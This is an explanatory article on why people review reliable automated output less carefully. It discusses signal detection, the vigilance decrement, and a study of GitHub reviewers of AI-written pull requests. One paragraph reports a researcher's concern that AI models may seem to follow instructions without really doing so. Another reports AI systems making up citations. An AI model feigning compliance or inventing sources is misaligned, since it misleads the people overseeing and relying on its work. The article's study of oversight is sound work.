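# Why people review reliable automated output less: limits of attention or lack of motivation

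## What reviewers do and how review can decline

Review is the step at which a person examines automated output before it takes effect and can accept, change or reject it. Radiologists review the regions that a program highlights on a scan, and software developers review code that AI systems write. Review exists because automated systems make mistakes, and it helps only to the extent that the reviewer finds them. When a system is usually right, the people who check its work tend to check less and to miss more of the errors that remain. Observers disagree about why. Reviewers may be lazy, lack the discipline to do what they meant to do, run into limits on attention, or have judged, reasonably, that more checking would take more effort than it was worth. These explanations call for different remedies. They also assume some agreement about what has declined, though several different aspects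 of review can decline.

### A developer and a pull request

Suppose a developer asks an AI system to make an online shop's checkout page accept discount codes. The system opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shop's software that waits for review before anyone merges it into the working version. The developer sees the old and new lines side by side and has to decide whether to accept the change. On GitHub, a service that hosts code and runs this process for many projects, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and a project's administrators can require approvals before a merge. GitHub also sells Copilot, an AI system that writes pull requests, and in *Review output from Copilot* it advises checking them thoroughly before merging. Where a project requires approvals, the developer who asked Copilot for the work cannot supply one, so a second person has to review it.

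To check a change thoroughly, a developer has to read the changed lines, work out what they will do, follow their effects into other parts of the program, and perhaps run the result. Suppose the change contains an error that gives customers a discount twice if they enter the same discount code twice. Nothing on the screen marks the error, so the developer will find it only by thinking of that case or trying it. Approving the change takes one click, which leaves the same record whether the developer spent twenty minutes on the code or never scrolled down. Many approvals are silent, meaning that they come without a written comment, so they don't show which of these happened.

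### Coverage, depth and detection rate

If forty such pull requests arrive every week, the developer may stop opening some of them, which lowers coverage, the share of outputs that a person looks at. Or the developer may open them all but read each less thoroughly, which lowers depth. The detection rate, the share of errors in the reviewed output that the reviewer catches, can fall along with depth or on its own.

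Coverage is the easiest to measure. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, defined it as the proportion of changes that had been reviewed. In one release of Qt, a framework for building applications, 10,003 of 10,163 changes (98%) had been reviewed, compared with 554 of 1,431 (39%) in a release of VTK, a graphics toolkit. Their second measure, participation, is how involved reviewers are in a review, which is close to depth. But it has to rely on traces such as discussion, which can mislead. McIntosh and colleagues suspected that approval without discussion adds little value. That is plausible for a project as a whole, but a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may also write nothing. The detection rate is the hardest to observe because its denominator includes the errors that nobody noticed.

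Deeper review normally catches more errors, with diminishing returns. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes, if one is present, is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With κ at five minutes, a five-minute review catches 63% of errors, a ten-minute review 86% and a fifteen-minute review 95%. Shortening a review from fifteen minutes to ten therefore lowers detection by 9 percentage points, while skipping a five-minute review lowers it by 63. Real reviewers may not follow this model's curve, since there are some errors a given developer would not find in a week. But the model shows how detection can fall even when review time stays the same. If the code is in an unfamiliar language, or the developer is tired, κ grows and a ten-minute review catches fewer errors.

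If errors are equally common in the pull requests a developer opens and the ones they don't, the share of all errors they catch is coverage multiplied by detection. For example, a developer who opens half the pull requests and catches 80% of the errors in those catches 40% of all errors. A developer who is good at judging which changes are risky will do better than 40%, and one who skips changes because they are long will probably do worse.

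### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer's decision to approve or object has four possible outcomes. Objecting to a bad change is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Objecting to a good change is a false alarm. Approving a good change is called a correct rejection, because the reviewer rejects the suspicion that the change is bad. False alarms matter because they take up someone's time and because a person who "fixes" sound code can break it. Accordingly, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include reducing the risks introduced by human intervention in the most demanding kind of oversight.

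Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, accounts for these outcomes with two quantities. Every change leaves the reviewer with some suspicion. Bad changes arouse more on average, but both kinds vary, so some good changes look worse than some bad ones. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell bad output from good. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer objects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same framework for people who check AI outputs and describe the second quantity as a response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

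If a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad changes, it can be measured in standard deviations, with the average for good changes set at 0. The average for bad changes is then d′ ("d prime"), the sensitivity. The reviewer objects to any change that arouses more suspicion than a threshold k, the criterion. The false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(k) and the hit rate is 1 − Φ(k − d′), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and k = 1 objects to 84% of the bad changes and 16% of the good ones.

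The first row of the table applies those rates to 1,000 changes of which 100 are bad. Each later row alters one thing.

| | Bad changes | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (d′ = 2, k = 1) | 100 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 773 |
| Better output | 10 | 8 | 2 | 157 | 835 |
| Laxer criterion (k = 2) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 930 |
| Poorer sensitivity (d′ = 1) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 143 | 807 |
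| Half the changes approved unread | 100 | 42 | 58 | 71 | 887 |

Approvals go up in every row. A manager who sees the approval rate climb from 77% to something in the eighties or nineties cannot tell from that number whether the AI system has improved, whether the developer now needs more convincing before objecting, or whether the developer no longer understands the code well enough to spot what is wrong with it. (Poorer sensitivity need not raise approvals. If confusion makes good changes look odd as well, the developer will object more often.)

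Knowing the detection rate helps, but it cannot distinguish a laxer criterion from poorer sensitivity. The rate is 50% in both cases, while there are 20 false alarms with the laxer criterion and 143 with the poorer sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, raise this problem in research on sustained attention, where many common tasks produce too few false alarms to compute criterion or sensitivity reliably. Accuracy scores can also hide a change in criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a paper on analysts who decide with AI help, argues that a system that recommends an answer changes how much evidence its users demand, whereas a system built around hypotheses leaves their thresholds about where they would be without AI. The title refers to the possibility that overall performance looks alike in both cases.

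In the last row, sensitivity (d′) is still 2 and the threshold (k) is still 1 for the changes that the developer read. But an analyst who pooled all 1,000 decisions would compute a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a threshold of about 1.4, and would wrongly conclude that the developer had become less able and less demanding. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes the same problem in people who watch for rare signals. A watcher who looks away or daydreams for part of the time produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a shifted threshold combined with lower sensitivity. In software review, a log of which files the developer opened would resolve some of the ambiguity, though a developer can open a file without reading it.

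### Complacency, bias and the vigilance decrement

Research on automation has its own vocabulary for declining review, and people easily mistake the terms for explanations.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. Klein and Feltmate think the meaning of the term is clear enough, but after some 75 years of experiments researchers still dispute whether the fall occurs because people become less sensitive, adopt a stricter standard for reporting a signal, or stop attending. Vigilance researchers call that stricter standard "conservative" because the observer reports less, while the table calls the same shift a laxer criterion because it describes a developer deciding whether to object. The term applies to a decline within a session, as when a developer misses more errors in the second hour than in the first, but not to a decline over months,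 as when a developer has checked less thoroughly since the spring, even on the first pull request of each morning.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has been reliable. Some definitions also treat it as a fault of character, as ordinary speech does. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes the definition used by the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US programme that collects incident reports from pilots and others: complacency is "self-satisfaction" that may lead to non-vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Applying that definition to a developer presumes that the developer felt self-satisfied and had no good grounds for trusting the system. A developer who skims the fortieth pull request after thirty-nine clean ones has monitored less, but may not feel self-satisfied and may have good reason to expect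 the fortieth to be fine. Defining complacency as reduced monitoring is more useful because it lets an observer record that monitoring fell and then look for the cause.

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, divides the resulting errors into omissions and commissions. In an omission, the person fails to act because the automated aid raised no alarm, as when a developer overlooks the double discount because an automatic code checker flagged nothing. In a commission, the person acts on bad advice. For example, the AI system might delete a safety check as redundant, and the developer might approve the deletion even though a failed test on the same page shows that something still depends on the check. The review's explanation is that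 attention has a central role in both complacency and bias. Both terms would still be useful if that theory were false.

The European Union's AI Act uses "automation bias" differently, to mean overtrust in AI outputs, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note. Overtrust is a state of mind, and a developer without it can still approve a bad change because they are rushed or distracted, or don't care what happens to the shop.

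### Worse review with less harm

All of these terms describe a reviewer, and a reviewer's performance is only half of what determines how many errors get through. For output that a person reviews, the number that escapes is the number of outputs × the error rate × (1 − the detection rate). (Lijo uses the same product for the chance that a single piece of work goes out with an error in it.)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 10%, and a reviewer detects 80% of errors. The reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors and misses 20. Then the system's error rate improves to 1%, and the reviewer's detection rate drops to 50%. Some drop is to be expected, since people detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In the next 1,000 outputs, the reviewer catches 5 of the 10 errors and misses 5. Users now encounter a quarter as many errors as before, even though the reviewer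 has become much worse at detecting them. If the reviewer had caught none, users would still have encountered only 10.

So a decline in review is not in itself a failure. Gaube and colleagues define the goal of oversight as mitigating risk sufficiently, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by hours spent reading. The example, however, counts all errors as equally severe. If each of the 5 remaining errors does more than four times the damage of each of the earlier 20, total harm has gone up. Higher volume can also undo the gain. At 5 escapes per 1,000 outputs, the total returns to 20 once the system produces 4,000 outputs in the time it used to take to produce 1,000.

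Users now encounter 15 fewer errors than before the system improved. But if the reviewer had kept detecting 80% of errors, only 2 would have reached users instead of 5. Whether those 3 additional errors matter depends on how much harm they would do and on what else the reviewer did with the attention.

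## Four explanations and how to tell them apart

In 2026 Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that AI models drive. The statement is mostly about a different danger, which Clubic's *Ce chercheur chez OpenAI est catégorique* also reports: AI models increasingly understand the situations they are in, and so may seem to follow instructions without really doing so. But the distinction between ability and will matters, because researchers who can no longer follow what a model has done need better tools, more time or less to follow, while more time will not help those who no longer want to follow it.

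Owning a piece of research involves more than reviewing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's AI agents completed successfully over six months still needed at least one human intervention. It also reports that internal channels where researchers used to ask colleagues for help have gone quiet. Researchers may no longer understand their projects well enough to ask a good question, or they may no longer care about the answer. Or they may have lost neither ability nor will, and have less reason to ask because a model now answers faster than a colleague would. A lack of will is also ambiguous, since a person may not care about a task, or may care and still not get round to it.

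### What would have to change

Consider again the developer who approves a change to an online shop's checkout page and misses an error that gives some customers their discount twice. The explanations differ on what would have had to change for the developer to catch the error.

A reviewer has reached a **capacity limit** if they could not do the review well in the given conditions, however much they wanted to. The developer may have had three minutes for 600 lines, been reading code for seven hours, or never worked in that programming language. More time, rest or training would help, but an appeal to conscience would not. Capacity depends on the situation as well as the person, so the same developer might find the error easily on a quieter day.

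**Laziness** means that the reviewer could do the review and owes it, but does not care enough about it to make the effort. The developer would have to care more. The word "owes" matters here. A volunteer who maintains a free piece of software at weekends and leaves a pull request unopened for a month is not lazy, because they never owed anyone a review. (If they approve it unopened, that is less clear, since other people will take the approval to mean that someone has looked.)

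**Lack of discipline** means that the reviewer is able to do the review and has resolved to do it, but doesn't follow through. Suppose the developer decides on Monday to run every change before approving it. By Thursday they are approving changes after reading only the summaries, though they still think the rule is a good one. The developer already cares enough, and to fix the problem they would have to follow through. If they had dropped the rule because they now thought it was a waste of time, they would have changed their mind rather than lacked discipline.

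In a **justified reduction**, the reviewer checks less because the evidence shows that further checking is not worth the effort, given what else they could do with the attention. On this explanation, the developer would have caught the double discount only if the evidence had given them more reason to check, for example if earlier changes to the discount code had contained errors. Whether the reduction was justified depends on what the developer had reason to believe at the time, so one missed error is not enough to decide this.

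The four explanations do not cover every case. A developer may believe that the AI system almost never makes mistakes because of a product demonstration and a good first week. This developer is able and motivated to review the output and has not broken a resolution, but the evidence does not justify checking less. They have misjudged the system's reliability and need better information. To the developer, this mistake feels the same as a justified reduction in checking, which is one reason to measure error rates instead of asking reviewers how reliable the system seems.

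Several explanations can also apply to the same person in the same week. The developer might skim changes to button colours for good reason, miss errors in the payment code because there is too much of it, and approve the last few changes on Friday because they don't care.

### Predictions

Suppose a company measures the developer's detection rate, perhaps by placing known errors (seeded errors) in the queue, and then changes one thing at a time. The table shows what should happen to the detection rate if only one explanation is correct. These predictions follow from the definitions, and experiments may complicate them. In the last column, the developer learns the true error rate, which is higher than they had thought.

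| | Stakes rise | Load falls | Reviewer takes a break | Reviewer makes a commitment | Reviewer learns the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | Little change | Rises if the limit was overload | Rises if the limit was fatigue | Little change | Little change |
| Laziness | Rises if the reviewer personally gains or loses | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless breaking it brings a penalty | Little change |
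| Lack of discipline | May rise | May rise | May rise | Rises | Little change |
| Justified reduction | Rises | Rises if the reviewer has no better use for the time | Little change | Little change, as the reviewer has no reason to make one | Rises |

Overload, in the first row, is the capacity limit that arises when output is too much or too complex for the time and working memory available. A lighter load relieves it. A developer who cannot read the programming language also has a capacity limit, but neither a lighter load nor a break would help. A capacity limit is therefore still possible even if neither column shows a change, and to rule it out the company would also have to try training.

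Laziness and justified reduction both respond to stakes, but not to the same stakes. If the shop grows from a hundred customers to a million, a double discount costs the company far more, and a developer who was skimming for good reason now has a good reason to stop. A developer who doesn't care what happens to the shop will not care about a bigger shop either, though they may respond to a bonus or the threat of losing their job. The last column separates them too. On hearing that one change in ten is faulty and not one in a hundred, the developer with good reasons revises them, and the lazy developer carries on. (Had the true rate turned out lower than expected, the developer with good reasons would have checked even less.)

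The row for lack of discipline has the vaguest entries because the size of the effects depends on why people break resolutions. A reviewer may find a resolution easier to keep when it requires less work or when breaking it has worse consequences. News about the error rate should matter less, since this developer already believes they should check more.

Someone running such a test would need to count false alarms as well as hits. For example, a developer with poor sensitivity (d′ = 1) and a threshold of k = 1 objects to 50 of 100 bad changes and 143 of 900 good ones. The company then announces that mistakes at checkout have become very expensive, and the developer lowers the threshold to 0. They now object to 84 of the bad changes, as many as a developer with twice the sensitivity caught at the old threshold, but also to 450 of the good ones. Their detection rate has risen by 34 percentage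 points, but they are no better at telling good code from bad, so the rise is not evidence that they could have done the review properly all along.

Changing one thing at a time can also hide causes that act together. Suppose the developer has three minutes for each pull request and also doesn't care about reviewing them. They won't use the extra time if the company only raises the limit to ten minutes, and they will try hard but still run out of time if it only offers a bonus. Since neither change helps alone, the company might conclude that neither time nor motivation was the problem, when the developer needed more of both.

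### Two hard cases

At six o'clock on a Friday, after eight hours of reading code, a developer says they can't face another pull request. The company offers $200 for one more. The developer accepts, reads it and finds the double discount, so they had not reached a capacity limit. But they weren't necessarily lazy to refuse at first, because they may not have owed the company a ninth hour. If the change could wait until Monday, stopping may even have been sensible.

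The case is harder to interpret if the developer takes the money, reads every line and still misses the error. Suppose they detect 80% of errors when fresh, 50% when tired, and 65% when tired and paid. Payment restored 15 of the 30 percentage points they lost to tiredness. The other 15 look like a capacity limit, at least at that price. "I was too tired" can therefore describe both what a person was able to do and what they were willing to do, and the person may not know how much each contributed.

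Suppose a developer who cares about the shop resolves to read a file carefully, but scrolls through it while thinking about dinner and approves the change, believing they have reviewed it. A capacity limit describes this better than a lack of discipline, though it might meet the literal definition of a lack of discipline because they didn't carry out their resolution. They couldn't return to careful reading because they never noticed they had stopped. Wanting more strongly to review the file would not have helped, since they thought they were already doing so. A change in conditions would help, such as a question about the file that nobody could answer without reading it.

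A developer who notices that their mind has wandered but keeps scrolling lacks discipline. Other cases fall between a lack of discipline and a limit of attention. A developer might know from experience that they lose focus after forty minutes and still schedule two hours of review without a break. They could not have stopped the lapse once it began, but they could have planned a shorter session. If lapses are rarer when more depends on the review, motivation affects how often they start, even though it can't end one the reviewer hasn't noticed.

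### Whether "cannot" and "will not" differ only in degree

The tired developer's case suggests an objection to the whole scheme. Someone who refuses $200 might accept $2,000, and someone who "cannot" concentrate for another hour might manage it if a life depended on the result. So perhaps a reviewer who "could not" do the review just wasn't offered enough. A critic could also argue the reverse, that the lazy reviewer is as unable to care as the tired one is to concentrate, because people can't decide to care about an online shop any more than they can decide to feel awake. Either way, "cannot" and "will not" differ only in degree, and any line between them is arbitrary.

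The objection is right that most ordinary tiredness and boredom are a matter of degree, but incentives can't overcome every limit. A bonus will not enable a developer to read 10,000 lines in a minute or master an unfamiliar programming language in an afternoon.

A person's place on the scale still determines which remedy is worth trying. If $20 would restore most of the developer's lost detection, the company should consider paying it. If it would take $2,000 for each pull request, and there are forty a week, the company would spend $80,000 a week on bonuses when it could hire several more reviewers for much less. It is then reasonable to say that the developer can't do the reviews, meaning that no incentive the company could sensibly offer would be enough. The boundary depends on the setting, since $2,000 is absurd for a checkout page but might be cheap for the software in a pacemaker. Managers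 can still work with it if they know roughly how much another dollar or another hour of rest would improve detection.

The remedies also differ in the version about caring. Even if the developer can't choose to care, the company can make the result matter more to them, for example by having them answer calls from customers whose discounts went wrong. That duty would do little for a developer who already cares but has only three minutes for each change.

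### Blame

The choice of label also affects whom people hold responsible. Many philosophers accept the principle, often associated with Immanuel Kant, that "ought implies can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If the developer could not have found the double discount under their working conditions, they did nothing wrong by missing it. But they may still have done something wrong, because a reviewer who can't review a change properly can usually decline to approve it, or tell the manager that forty pull requests a week are too many. If the manager set that workload knowing how it would affect review, the manager could have acted differently too.

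Observers often misjudge the cause because people tend to explain other people's failures by their character and underrate the situation. Psychologists call this correspondence bias or the fundamental attribution error. A manager looking into the double discount sees the developer's name on the approval, but the other thirty-nine pull requests that week are much less visible.

*Is Human Laziness The Real Problem With LLMs?* gives both kinds of explanation. The essay discusses a report that more than 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, an AI research conference, contained over 100 citations that AI systems had made up. Early on, the author blames researchers who were "too lazy to use GenAI properly". Towards the end, the author is sure they "weren't lazy people" and blames the pressure to keep publishing, without having given any new facts about them. By the definitions used here, that pressure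 could count as a capacity limit if it left the researchers no time to check. If it only made writing another paper more attractive than checking this one, they could have checked and chose not to.

A capacity limit is an unlikely explanation for invented citations. The essay describes a California case in which about nine of the 27 citations in a ten-page legal brief were wrong in some way, and two of the cases did not exist. Looking up 27 cases at two minutes each takes less than an hour, and a lawyer needs no special skill to discover that a case doesn't exist. Other explanations remain. The lawyer may not have cared, may have meant to check but run out of time before the filing deadline, or may have believed that the AI system looked its citations up. On this last possibility, the essay's author replies that introductory courses have warned about made-up output for almost three years,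 which makes ignorance less likely but doesn't rule it out. A capacity limit is more plausible for the double discount, because a developer can't look it up, and even a conscientious one with plenty of time might not think of it.

A reviewer who checks less for good reason shouldn't be blamed, even when an error gets through. A developer who has good evidence for skimming a thousand low-risk changes will probably still approve a bad one eventually, and the skimming will then look like negligence. But a lazy reviewer would also like to claim that the evidence made checking unnecessary, so it helps to ask whether the developer had the evidence before they began to check less or found it afterwards.

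### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have only records of reviewers' activity. AIDev, a public dataset, contains pull requests that AI coding agents opened on GitHub between January and July 2025, in projects that at least 100 users had starred. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used it to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in chronological order, compared the earlier half with the later half, and also divided them into tenths.

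| | Earlier | Later | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |
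| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

The approval rates look low because many reviews end in comments without a verdict. Approvals still rose, and inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

The last row measures the time from the opening of a pull request to the submission of the review, and the pull request may spend most of that time waiting. If an agent opens one at 6 p.m. and a developer approves it at 7:30 the next morning, that counts as 13.5 hours, whether the developer spent forty minutes reading it or forty seconds. Yu and colleagues suggest growing backlogs, a lower priority for routine AI work, or a change in when agents submitted their work as possible explanations.

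There is good evidence that these reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved AI-written changes 30.7% of the time and human-written ones 37.8% of the time. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for AI-written ones. (In July it was 22.2%, but from only 207 reviews.) The comparison uses monthly totals and does not follow the same individuals across both kinds of work, since only 26 reviewers had enough data on AI-written changes in both periods for that. It also doesn't explain why approvals of human work fell. Teams may, for instance, have been handing routine changes to AI agents and leaving harder ones to people.

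The comparison also can't separate worse reviewing from better code. If AI agents improved and human programmers did not, approvals would rise only for AI-written code. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that the change was in the reviewers. The typical size of an AI-written pull request stayed about the same, but code can get better without getting shorter. Among people who had reviewed work from more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot (9.8 percentage points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7). If a single agent had improved, its rate should have risen more than the others. But all of these agents received updates during 2025, so they may have improved together. In a regression, approval was associated with how many reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. However, each reviewer's number of reviews increases over time, so it is hard to separate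 the effect of experience from that of the date.

### What fewer comments can mean

Yu and colleagues consider three readings of these figures. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the code deserves more trust. They may have been struggling with a backlog, which made them slower and eventually more inclined to approve. Or they may have fallen into what the paper calls reflexive habituation, inspecting less after repeated good experiences. In the terms used here, the trust reading is a justified reduction if the evidence supported it, and the backlog reading is overload. Habituation is harder to classify because "inspecting less after repeated good experiences" could describe someone whose attention has failed, someone who has stopped caring, or someone who has drawn a sensible conclusion from those experiences.

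The paper finds little support for the backlog explanation, since how long a pull request waited was barely related to whether the reviewer approved it. It favors habituation over trust because reviewers left fewer comments, and the drop was largest among those whose approvals rose most (a correlation of −0.56). If reviewers had only come to trust the code more, the paper argues, they would have approved more of it but inspected it as deeply as before.

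That argument has two weaknesses. First, better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Suppose the average AI-written pull request went from two flaws worth mentioning to 1.6, and reviewers commented on half of them throughout. Comments would fall from 1.0 per review to 0.8, almost exactly the fall in the data, while depth and detection stayed the same. Second, justified trust may also reduce depth. When errors become rarer, another minute of reading finds fewer of them, so a reasonable person may well read less. The authors grant that some of the reduction in effort could be rational, but think it went further than that. They had no direct measure of code quality, so it is hard to say how large a reduction would have been reasonable. They call this limitation crucial and say that if the agents really did improve, the rise in approvals would be rational.

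The link between approvals and comments may also be partly arithmetic. People who approve a change often have nothing to add, while a review that ends without a verdict usually consists of comments. Suppose approvals never carried inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, early and late. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would then have lowered the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79, even if nobody changed how they wrote either kind of review. That assumption is extreme, and some approvals surely do come with comments, so this can't account for the whole fall. But the two trends are not independent evidence that reviewers were trying less.

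In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, two of the same researchers and a new colleague (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the text of 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers, taken from the same dataset. They expected reviewers who were making little effort to write vaguer and more repetitive comments. They measured the variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific files, lines or names in the code, and whether each comment asked a question, included some code or used a word like "rename" or "should". None of these four measures declined significantly with experience. By the last measure, 73% of comments were constructive in the first tenth of reviews and 71% in the last tenth. The average length of comments went from 17.6 words to 17.5. Approvals rose as before, which is expected because the reviews were the same.

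The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the comments were, and found that a reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would produce. But different reviewers' comments changed in different ways, with no general trend towards emptier remarks. Where wording and approval rates changed in a consistent order, approval rates changed first, so the wording gave no early warning of rising approvals.

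This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers write a perfunctory comment under every change. It is weaker evidence about how carefully they inspect the code, because the measures apply only to comments that somebody wrote. A developer would leave fewer but equally informative comments either by reading one pull request in three carefully and approving the rest unread, or by reading everything carefully and finding fewer problems. The measures are also crude, since any comment with a question mark counts as constructive.

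Yu and colleagues suggest that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test. Those would help, but a project whose code improved while its reviewers got worse might see no change in defects. Researchers would also have to estimate how many errors the code contained before review, for example by paying experts to examine a random sample at length. If reviewers were catching a smaller share of errors, finding out why would mean changing something they face, such as halving one group's pull requests for a month while leaving another group's unchanged.

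## How attention fails over time and when errors are rare

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments on people watching for signals, varying one condition of the task at a time. The main argument that people miss errors because of a capacity limit comes from these experiments. People detect a smaller share of signals the longer they watch, even when they are trying to keep their performance up. If wanting to do well doesn't prevent the decline, the argument goes, they must have reached a limit on what they can do.

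### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared on radar as small blips. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes the observers as extensively trained and obviously motivated. They still missed more and more blips as a flight went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

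Mackworth built a test that kept the dullness of the job but almost nothing else. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end of a two-hour session. Other laboratories found similarly shaped curves. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three, all from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. The detection rate drops from near 85% to about 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. In many later studies the decline ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

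The decline occurs in many watching tasks but not all, so a manager can't assume it will occur in a particular one. When the psychologist Jack Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays with 6 to 36 places to watch, the observers' performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Peter Hancock argues that laboratories create the decline by forcing people to keep watch over something that doesn't matter to them. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reply that it also appears in realistic studies of automated driving and in military surveillance, but they cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall with time.

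The second premise, that people are trying, is harder to establish. Some of Mackworth's observers took a half-hour break after the first half-hour and recovered completely. Others had to listen for telephone instructions while they watched, which made them worse overall. But their detection rose sharply after the only call, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Another group watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

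Observers could have improved after the telephone call because it motivated them or because it interrupted the task. If they could do much better as soon as someone asked them to, they can't have been at their limit beforehand. But the call also broke up a monotonous hour, which may have been enough to help. Klein and Feltmate class it as an interruption, like the half-hour break, and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas Shalev calls the message motivating. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because no group received a call about something unrelated to the task.

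Shalev concludes that people lack the capacity to sustain performance over long periods. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. That may be true, but most employers would accept the detection rate of the first ten minutes, and Mackworth's telephone group evidently still had some unused capacity to reach it after an hour.

Watchers' own reports about the work are better evidence of effort. Grier (2003) cites a finding that people who are absent-minded in everyday life detect as many signals as other people on a traditional vigilance task, but rate the task as more mentally demanding. They seem to get the same result by working harder. That counts against the idea that watchers simply stop trying, although it doesn't show that they work as hard in the second hour as in the first.

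### What might run short

Psychologists have offered three main theories of what might be limited when attention fails over time, and each predicts something different for easy and hard tasks.

According to the depleted-resource account, each decision about whether an event is a signal uses some of a limited mental resource. Events arrive faster than the resource recovers, so less is available for each later decision, and the watcher begins to miss signals. A harder task uses the resource faster, so detection should decline more steeply.

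On the understimulation account, attention fails because too little happens. The watcher gets bored, withdraws attention, and either responds mechanically or starts to think about something else. Attention should then fail most on easy, repetitive tasks, and making the task more varied or more demanding should help.

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek concluded that neither of the other two answers explains the full range of findings, and proposed a third in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. They suppose that the total amount of attention stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. Holding attention on a task takes executive control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction. As this control weakens over time, attention drifts from the task to the watcher's own thoughts.

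A numerical example shows why difficulty matters on this account. Suppose an easy task needs 30% of a person's attention and a hard one needs 80%, and that 10% of their attention has drifted away after ten minutes and 50% after an hour. At ten minutes, the remaining 90% is enough for either task. After an hour, the remaining 50% is still more than enough for the easy task but too little for the hard one.

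| Account | Easy, repetitive task | Hard task | What should restore detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resource | Small decline | Large decline | Rest, or work that uses different resources |
| Understimulation | Large decline | Small decline | Variety, or more to do |
| Resource control | Attention drifts, at first with little effect on detection | The same drift causes misses sooner | Whatever helps the watcher keep hold of the task |

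Studies disagree on whether harder tasks make attention decline more over time. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which more demanding tasks produced a larger decline and sleep deprivation made it worse, as the depleted-resource account predicts. They also cite studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and better when the task was more engaging. In *Models of sustained attention*, Esterman and Rothlein (2019) also note that easier tasks sometimes lead to larger declines. One experiment found a marked decline at low and high mental load but none at moderate load, though later studies have not always replicated this.

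Part of the confusion may come from the word "hard", since experimenters can make a task harder in different ways. Making the signals fainter adds strain but not interest. Speeding up the events removes the short rests between them, while adding more things to watch may keep the observer awake. For a code reviewer, a long change in a familiar style and a short change full of unfamiliar ideas are both hard, but there is no reason to expect attention to fail in the same way on each.

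Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the depleted-resource account by varying rest, which gives a cleaner test than varying difficulty. They showed 266 students small ovals that flashed every 1.2 seconds and asked them to press a key when an oval appeared slightly further from the centre than usual. After a short time, one group rested for about 1.8 minutes, one switched to watching for a particular letter, and one carried on with the ovals. Then all of them did the oval task again.

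Helton and Russell measured sensitivity with A′, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in the students who had rested, but fell from 0.910 to 0.886 in those who had watched for letters and from 0.908 to 0.883 in those who had worked continuously. Responses slowed in every group, by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 after continuous work. In a second experiment with 521 students and two further kinds of interruption, rest was again best and continuous work worst.

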